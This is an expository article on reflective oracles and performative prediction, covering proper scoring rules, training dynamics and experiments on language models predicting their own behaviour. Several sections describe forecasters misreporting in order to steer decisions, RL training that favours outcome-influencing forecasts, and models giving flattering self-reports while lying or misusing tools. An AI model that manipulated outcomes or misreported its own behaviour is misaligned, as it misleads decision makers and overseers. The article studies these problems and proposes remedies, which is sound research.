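Apart from the larger alphabets, the recent work studies what a predictor can do with the oracle. Kusum considers rules that cover only part of a sequence. For example, every even bit might repeat the bit before it, while the odd bits may follow no computable pattern. Ordinary Solomonoff induction can fail to learn this rule if someone chooses the odd bits based on its forecasts, but Kusum proves that the reflective version always learns it.

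The proof compares the predictor with a hypothesis that follows the rule on even bits and copies the predictor's forecasts on odd bits. A machine with the oracle can compute this hypothesis, so the predictor gives it some weight, say 1/1024. Both give the same probabilities on odd bits, so the probabilities the predictor gives to the correct even bits must multiply to at least 1/1024. It can therefore give the correct even bit a probability of 1/2 or less at most ten times, however long the sequence is.

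Kusum also proves a form of calibration that holds on every sequence. If the predictor gives probabilities near 0.7 infinitely often, for example, the proportion of 1s among those bits eventually stays near 0.7. For logical inductors, the corresponding theorem guarantees only that the average error keeps returning to zero, unless the inductor also receives suitable feedback. Kusum's results limit the errors of a predictor that has the oracle, but they don't give a program that approximates the oracle a way to measure how far off it is.

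Kusum also shows that a single predictor's forecasts can hold as much information as all the hypotheses together. Kusum alters the predictor's forecasts after histories that consist of some number of 1s followed by a 0. Each of these histories stores one probability p from one hypothesis, as a forecast of (1 + p)/3. If p is 0.6, the forecast is about 0.533, and tripling the forecast and subtracting 1 recovers p. No sequence passes through more than one such history, so the change lowers the probability that the predictor gives any sequence by at most a factor of three. An ordinary program that can look up the altered predictor's forecasts can compute every hypothesis without calling the oracle. Whether the unaltered predictor's forecasts already contain this information is an open question.

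## What does the idealization say about real predictors that influence what they predict?

A forecast can change the event it describes. A traffic warning sends drivers onto other roads, and a forecast of a bank run can start one. Researchers call such forecasts performative. The theory of reflective oracles shows that a forecast's influence on its subject does not by itself rule out accurate probabilities. But the theory does not establish which accurate forecast a real predictor will reach, how long that will take, or whether the result will be good for anyone.

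### One number for everyone

Suppose an event happens exactly when the published forecast of its probability is below 1/2. Then no published forecast can be accurate, because any number below 1/2 makes the event certain and any number 1/2 or higher makes it impossible.

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give almost the same example about an epidemic. Policy makers order social distancing if the forecast puts the probability of many infections above 1/2, and distancing always prevents them. A forecast above 1/2 therefore leads to few infections, and any other forecast leads to many. Boeken and colleagues define a correct forecast as one that equals the probability that results from publishing it, so a correct forecast is a fixed point. They connect this interpretation to 1954 papers by Grunberg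 and Modigliani and by Simon.

A reflective oracle does not give us a better number to publish. If we write the event as a program that consults the oracle, with an output of 1 meaning that the event happens, we get the liar machine. When asked whether the event's probability is above 1/2, the oracle says yes half the time, so the event has probability 1/2. But once we know which answer the program received, the outcome is certain, and it is the opposite of what the answer suggests. The event can't happen after a yes and must happen after a no.

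The oracle is therefore accurate only before it draws its answer. A gambler who sees the answer the oracle gives the program and bets accordingly loses every time.

A gambler who privately asks the oracle the same question does better. Fallenstein and colleagues assume that separate calls are independent, so a private answer reveals nothing about the answer the program received.

| Answer the program receives | The event | A bet on that answer | A bet on a separate, private answer |
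|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Does not happen | Loses | Wins half the time |
| No | Happens | Loses | Wins half the time |

To anyone who hasn't seen the program's answer, the event is like a fair coin toss, so they can't guess it correctly more than half the time. The oracle's method suits a predictor that gives each user a fresh, private answer, but not an agency that publishes one figure for everyone.

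### When an accurate public number exists

An agency can publish an accurate figure if people react gradually. Suppose readers start taking precautions at different thresholds, so that the event's probability falls steadily from 1 to 0 as the forecast rises from 0 to 1. A forecast of 1/2 is then accurate even after everyone has read it. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) notes that Brouwer's theorem guarantees an accurate forecast whenever the probabilities of the outcomes vary continuously with the forecast. So the problem in the epidemic example comes from the abrupt reaction at 1/2, not from the feedback alone.

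Another remedy is to make the forecast conditional on the policy. In the epidemic example, "many infections without distancing, few with it" is correct whatever the policy makers decide, because publishing the forecast affects infections only through the policy. Boeken and colleagues prove that when we know only which quantities influence which, this condition is necessary and sufficient to guarantee that a correct forecast exists.

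Agents that play Nash equilibria with a reflective oracle also ask conditional questions, since each compares what would happen under its two actions. But the answers depend on other agents that consult the same oracle about the same game. Fixing one agent's action doesn't remove the feedback between the others and the oracle, so these agents still need a fixed point.

### Which of the oracle's assumptions matter most?

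Real forecasters make errors, unlike the oracle, but errors alone do little harm. Suppose a forecaster answers the liar machine's question by estimating the probability that the machine outputs 1. Suppose also that the estimates are too high by 0.01 on average, with random errors spread evenly over 0.05 on either side of that average. The machine then outputs 1 with probability about 0.491 instead of 0.5. The random errors randomize the machine's output, as the oracle's coin does, provided the machine can't predict them.

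That proviso is harder to meet in practice. Computers usually produce "random" numbers by running a deterministic program from a starting value, the seed. An opponent that has a copy of the predictor and knows its seed can compute every answer in advance. In Matching Pennies, such an opponent wins every round, whereas it would win half on average against an unpredictable coin. Keeping the predictor's answers private doesn't help, because the opponent can generate them itself.

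A deterministic predictor can still publish 1/2 and be right if the world supplies its own randomness. But if the world is deterministic too, each forecast makes the event either certain or impossible, so only forecasts of 0 and 1 could be accurate. If the event happens exactly when the forecast is below 1/2, both are wrong, because forecasting 0 makes the event happen and forecasting 1 prevents it.

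Language models can choose their words randomly or deterministically. A model computes a probability for each possible next word, or piece of a word, and a separate step picks one at random according to those probabilities. Users can set the "temperature" of this step to 0, so that it always picks the most probable word. The model's answers then lack the randomness that lets a reflective oracle avoid contradiction.

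The idealization also assumes unlimited computation, which no real predictor has. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes that a neural network trained on the behavior of interacting agents still always returns a prediction, because it avoids the infinite regress by not simulating the agents. That prediction may be wrong, and the paper suggests that an imperfect model could improve it by explicitly reasoning through a few rounds of "they expect this, so I will do that".

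Whether more rounds help depends on how the event's probability changes with the forecast. If the event happens exactly when the forecast is below 1/2, an initial guess of 0.3 leads to 1, then 0, then 1 again, so each extra round reverses the forecast. Suppose instead that the event has probability 0.36 + 0.4p when the forecast is p. An initial guess of 0.8 then leads to 0.68, then 0.632, then about 0.613, and each extra round brings the forecast closer to 0.6, the only accurate one.

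The last assumption is that everyone shares one oracle. Copies of a single language model come closest, since they have the same learned weights. But calls to the oracle are independent, whereas two copies given the same prompt at temperature 0 give identical answers, so if they played Matching Pennies, the player who wants to mismatch would lose every round. Models from different companies don't even share weights. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* calls the agreement between users of one oracle "precomputed consistency", and leaves it to future work to find a method that achieves something similar without it.

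### Forecasters who gain by being wrong

The oracle has no goals, and its answers are correct by definition. A real forecaster needs an incentive to be accurate, usually a scoring rule, which assigns a score to a forecast based on the outcome. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score.

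The Brier score is strictly proper. A forecaster who reports p pays a penalty of (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. If the true probability is q, the expected penalty is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term (p − q)² measures how inaccurate the report is, and q(1 − q) measures how unpredictable the event is. If the forecast can't affect q, the forecaster can reduce only the inaccuracy, and does best by reporting q. If the forecast affects q, the forecaster can also gain by making the event more predictable.

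Oesterheld and colleagues study events whose probability changes in proportion to the forecast, such as the one above with probability 0.36 + 0.4p. The table shows what a forecaster can expect from different reports on that event.

| Report | True probability | Inaccuracy | Unpredictability | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.2400 | 0.240 |
| 0.7 | 0.64 | 0.0036 | 0.2304 | 0.234 |
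| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.0144 | 0.2176 | 0.232 |
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.0324 | 0.2016 | 0.234 |
| 1.0 | 0.76 | 0.0576 | 0.1824 | 0.240 |

The best report is 0.8, but the event then happens only 68 percent of the time. A forecaster who claims certainty does as well as one who reports the only accurate number.

Changing the scoring rule would not solve the problem in general. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any strictly proper rule and any forecast that gives every outcome some chance, there is a world where that forecast is the only accurate one but another forecast scores better. This conflict is also typical. If the world's reaction to forecasts is smooth but otherwise random in a suitable sense, then with probability 1 no forecast that gives every outcome some chance is both accurate and best-scoring.

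They also limit how large the error can be. With two outcomes and the Brier score, the gap between the best report and the true probability is at most the strength of the forecast's influence times the report's distance from 1/2. In the example this is 0.4 × 0.3, or 0.12, which is exactly the gap between 0.8 and 0.68. In 948 randomly generated worlds with five outcomes each, the distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities averaged 0.10. (This is the square root of the summed squared differences.)

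For events with two outcomes, a specially designed scoring rule can make the gap as small as one likes, but it makes the stakes extremely uneven. A forecaster might lose millions of dollars for a small error near 2/3 and a few cents for the same error near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the gap arbitrarily small for every world with a given limit on the forecast's influence.

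*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows that strictly proper scoring rules can reward forecasters for manipulating the world. It also presents a simple class of rules that removes this incentive in a model that includes audits.

### Paying for accuracy without paying for influence

Conditional forecasts guarantee that a correct answer exists, but they don't ensure that the forecaster has an incentive to report it. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from Othman and Sandholm. A decision maker who wants an event to happen must choose between action 0, which gives the event probability 0.5, and action 1, which gives it probability 0.25. If the forecaster reports these probabilities honestly, the decision maker takes action 0, and the forecaster's expected Brier penalty is 0.25.

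Suppose the forecaster instead reports 0.2 for action 0 and still reports 0.25 for action 1. The decision maker then takes action 1, which is the worse action, and the forecaster's expected penalty falls to about 0.19. The forecaster isn't penalized for the false report, and the forecast looks accurate, because nobody finds out what would have happened under action 0.

Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, proposes making several forecasters compete, so that one can gain only at another's expense. If the decision maker rewards each of two equally well-informed forecasters according to its own score minus its rival's, neither gains by steering the decision toward a more predictable action, because that makes the task easier for both. Hudson proves that this kind of competition removes the incentive to influence the decision. In experiments in a toy environment, it also improved accuracy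 and could eliminate manipulation the forecasters had learned earlier.

Boeken and colleagues instead score a forecast by estimating only the inaccuracy term, leaving out the event's unpredictability. In the table above, the honest report of 0.6 would then have an expected penalty of 0, and the report of 0.8 a penalty of 0.0144. For the Brier score, the estimate needs at least two outcomes under the same forecast and the same condition. That is feasible for a traffic forecast that thousands of drivers receive, but a forecast of a single election produces only one outcome.

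### Where training leads

Training may not lead a forecaster to the forecast that scores best. Oesterheld and colleagues show that the outcome depends on the training method, even when the scoring rule stays the same.

In one method, the forecaster issues a forecast, observes the outcome, and adjusts the forecast to fit that outcome better, without accounting for the forecast's effect on the outcome. In the example with probability 0.36 + 0.4p, a forecaster that predicts 0.8 sees the event happen 68 percent of the time, so its adjustments lower the forecast on average. The adjustments average to zero only at 0.6, the accurate forecast.

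Another method, used by policy gradients in reinforcement learning, is to try different forecasts and reinforce those that score well. This automatically takes the forecast's influence into account, because forecasts that make events more predictable earn better scores. In the example it leads to 0.8. Oesterheld and colleagues add that an outer search over the training algorithm's settings can introduce the same preference for predictable events, if the search rewards total score.

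Language models first learn to predict text that people have already written, so most of these predictions don't influence the outcome. If a company later used reinforcement learning to reward forecasts that come true, and the forecasts reached people who could act on them, training would favor forecasts that influence events. This is an inference from the theory, not an observation of a deployed model.

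Training that ignores the forecast's influence does not always converge. Suppose an event happens exactly when the forecast is below 1/2, and the forecaster moves its forecast 2 percent of the way toward each outcome. If the forecast starts at 0.495, the event happens and the forecast rises to 0.505. The event then doesn't happen, and the forecast falls back to 0.495. The average forecast is 0.5 and the event happens every other time, so the forecasts are accurate on average. But anyone who sees the forecast to three decimal places can predict the event perfectly. A logical inductor's prices for sentences about those same prices are also accurate only on average.

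Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this kind of training approaches an accurate forecast from nearby starting points if the forecast's influence is weak enough. For the Brier score and two outcomes, this means that a small change in the forecast must change the event's probability by a smaller amount. The lower the ratio of the second change to the first, the faster the error shrinks. If the forecaster retrains fully after each round, a ratio of 0.4 shrinks the error by 60 percent per round, while a ratio of 0.99 takes about 69 rounds to halve it.

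Their example of a bank run shows how much can depend on the starting point. A newspaper publishes the probability of a run, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. Given how readers respond, forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent would all be accurate. If the newspaper starts at 58 percent and retrains repeatedly, its forecast falls toward 10 percent. If it starts at 62 percent, the forecast rises toward 90 percent. The 10 and 90 percent forecasts are both accurate and have the same expected Brier penalty, 0.09, but at 90 percent the bank will probably fail.

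A newspaper that optimized its expected Brier score would do worse still, because in this example it would forecast that a run is certain. Publishing that forecast raises the true probability of a run to 94.6 percent and lowers the expected penalty to 0.054.

### How well do language models predict themselves?

Researchers have begun to measure whether language models can predict their own behavior at all.

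*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes an experiment in which Binder and colleagues fine-tuned a model to predict its own behavior in hypothetical situations. It did so more accurately than a second model trained on records of the first model's behavior. This suggests that the first model had information about itself that its behavior didn't reveal. But when Song and colleagues compared models' stated judgments about sentences with the probabilities the models assign to those sentences, they found that a model's judgments matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

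Binder's result also has a simpler explanation. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports other researchers' argument that models are better at predicting any model that resembles them, and a model resembles itself most closely. Even so, an accurate self-prediction is useful whatever its source.

In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) test only how accurately models predict their own behavior. In one of their nine tasks, a model predicts whether an edit to a prompt would change its answer, and the researchers then run both versions. In one example, they added a short misleading statement to a school mathematics problem whose answer is 623. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both predicted that their answers would stay the same, but the edit led GPT-5.5 to answer 622 in 9 of 10 trials and Gemini 3.1 Pro to do so in all 10. In another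 task, Claude Opus 4.7 put the probability that its code would call certain built-in functions at 0.92, but only one of five code samples called them.

Zeng and colleagues compare each model with a dummy predictor that uses only the behavior's overall frequency, because a model whose answers change in 5 percent of cases could be right 95 percent of the time by always predicting "no change". By this standard, current models have some skill at predicting themselves but are far from the maximum.

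*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) examines whether such predictions contain anything specific to the model that makes them. The study measured how often models gave in to pressure, misused tools, lied and so on, in nine evaluations with 12 model entries from six laboratories. It then compared several ways of predicting how these rates vary between situations, using correlation, where 1 means a perfect linear match and 0 means no linear relationship.

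| Basis for the prediction | Average correlation with behavior |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The same, with its measured behavior in other situations | 0.19 |
| The model's answer about itself, with the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about AI agents in general, with the exact test questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, with the exact test questions | 0.35 |
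| Other models' measured behavior | 0.53 |

Asking about AI agents in general worked at least as well as asking a model about itself. The self-reports were also flattering. Where a high rate is harmful, models put their own rate 0.15 lower on average than a generic agent's. The study's frontier models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, were better at predicting how AI assistants behave but no better at identifying which tendencies were their own.

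The similarity between the models may explain part of this result. On some evaluations, Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4 percent of the reliable variation is specific to one model, which leaves little for self-knowledge to add. Their estimate rises to about 97 percent on evaluations of agents that must follow a policy, yet self-prediction was still weak. In those evaluations, however, the models saw only the opening of a long interaction, so the task was hard for any predictor.

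Training on a model's own record can improve these predictions, but it raises the fixed-point problem again. Blandfort and Pawar found that fine-tuning a model on its measured behavior also changed that behavior, so the tuned model's predictions partly described the model before tuning. Zeng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to improve overall predictive skill in three families of open models, mostly with labels from each model before training. They consider this a reasonable approximation because the training changes the models only slightly. This amounts to assuming that learning to predict only weakly influences the behavior being predicted.

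These experiments also leave out the hardest case, in which the model sees its own prediction before it acts. Zeng and colleagues ask for the prediction in a separate query. A test closer to the liar machine would show the model its prediction and then measure whether the prediction still held.

### Models that forecast both actions and observations

The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* predict their own actions along with everything else. The paper argues that foundation models, the large networks behind today's chatbots and software agents, have a similar structure. A single network predicts the next item in a sequence, whether that item is something it observes or something it does. The paper also compares its agents' planning with that of existing systems such as MuZero, which learns a model of its environment and uses it to look a few moves ahead.

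The parallel is closest over a single step. A language model that picks its next word according to its own probabilities is, by construction, correct about that word's chances. Nothing guarantees that it can predict where a long chain of reasoning will end. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) includes tests of both short-range and long-range self-prediction. In one, a model must name the first, second or third word of the answer it would give. In another, it must predict what it would conclude about an ethical dilemma after reasoning step by step.

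*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* itself gives several reasons for doubt. Its agents start with a prior over all possible worlds and update it exactly on one unbroken history. Foundation models learn through small adjustments to their parameters, using large collections of separate text fragments. Some theoretical work suggests that such training can approximate Bayesian inference, but nobody has yet shown how to make a network do so reliably from a prior that favors simple explanations, which the theory needs in a changing world.

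Another difficulty is that the theory's guarantee of accurate mutual prediction requires a grain of truth, meaning that each agent gives some weight to the world it is actually in. The theory's agents must consider worlds that contain programs with access to the oracle, and no ordinary program can compute everything such worlds do. The paper concedes that a neural network will therefore probably give no weight to its actual world. The guarantee would then not apply, and whether the benefits would fade gradually or disappear is an open question.
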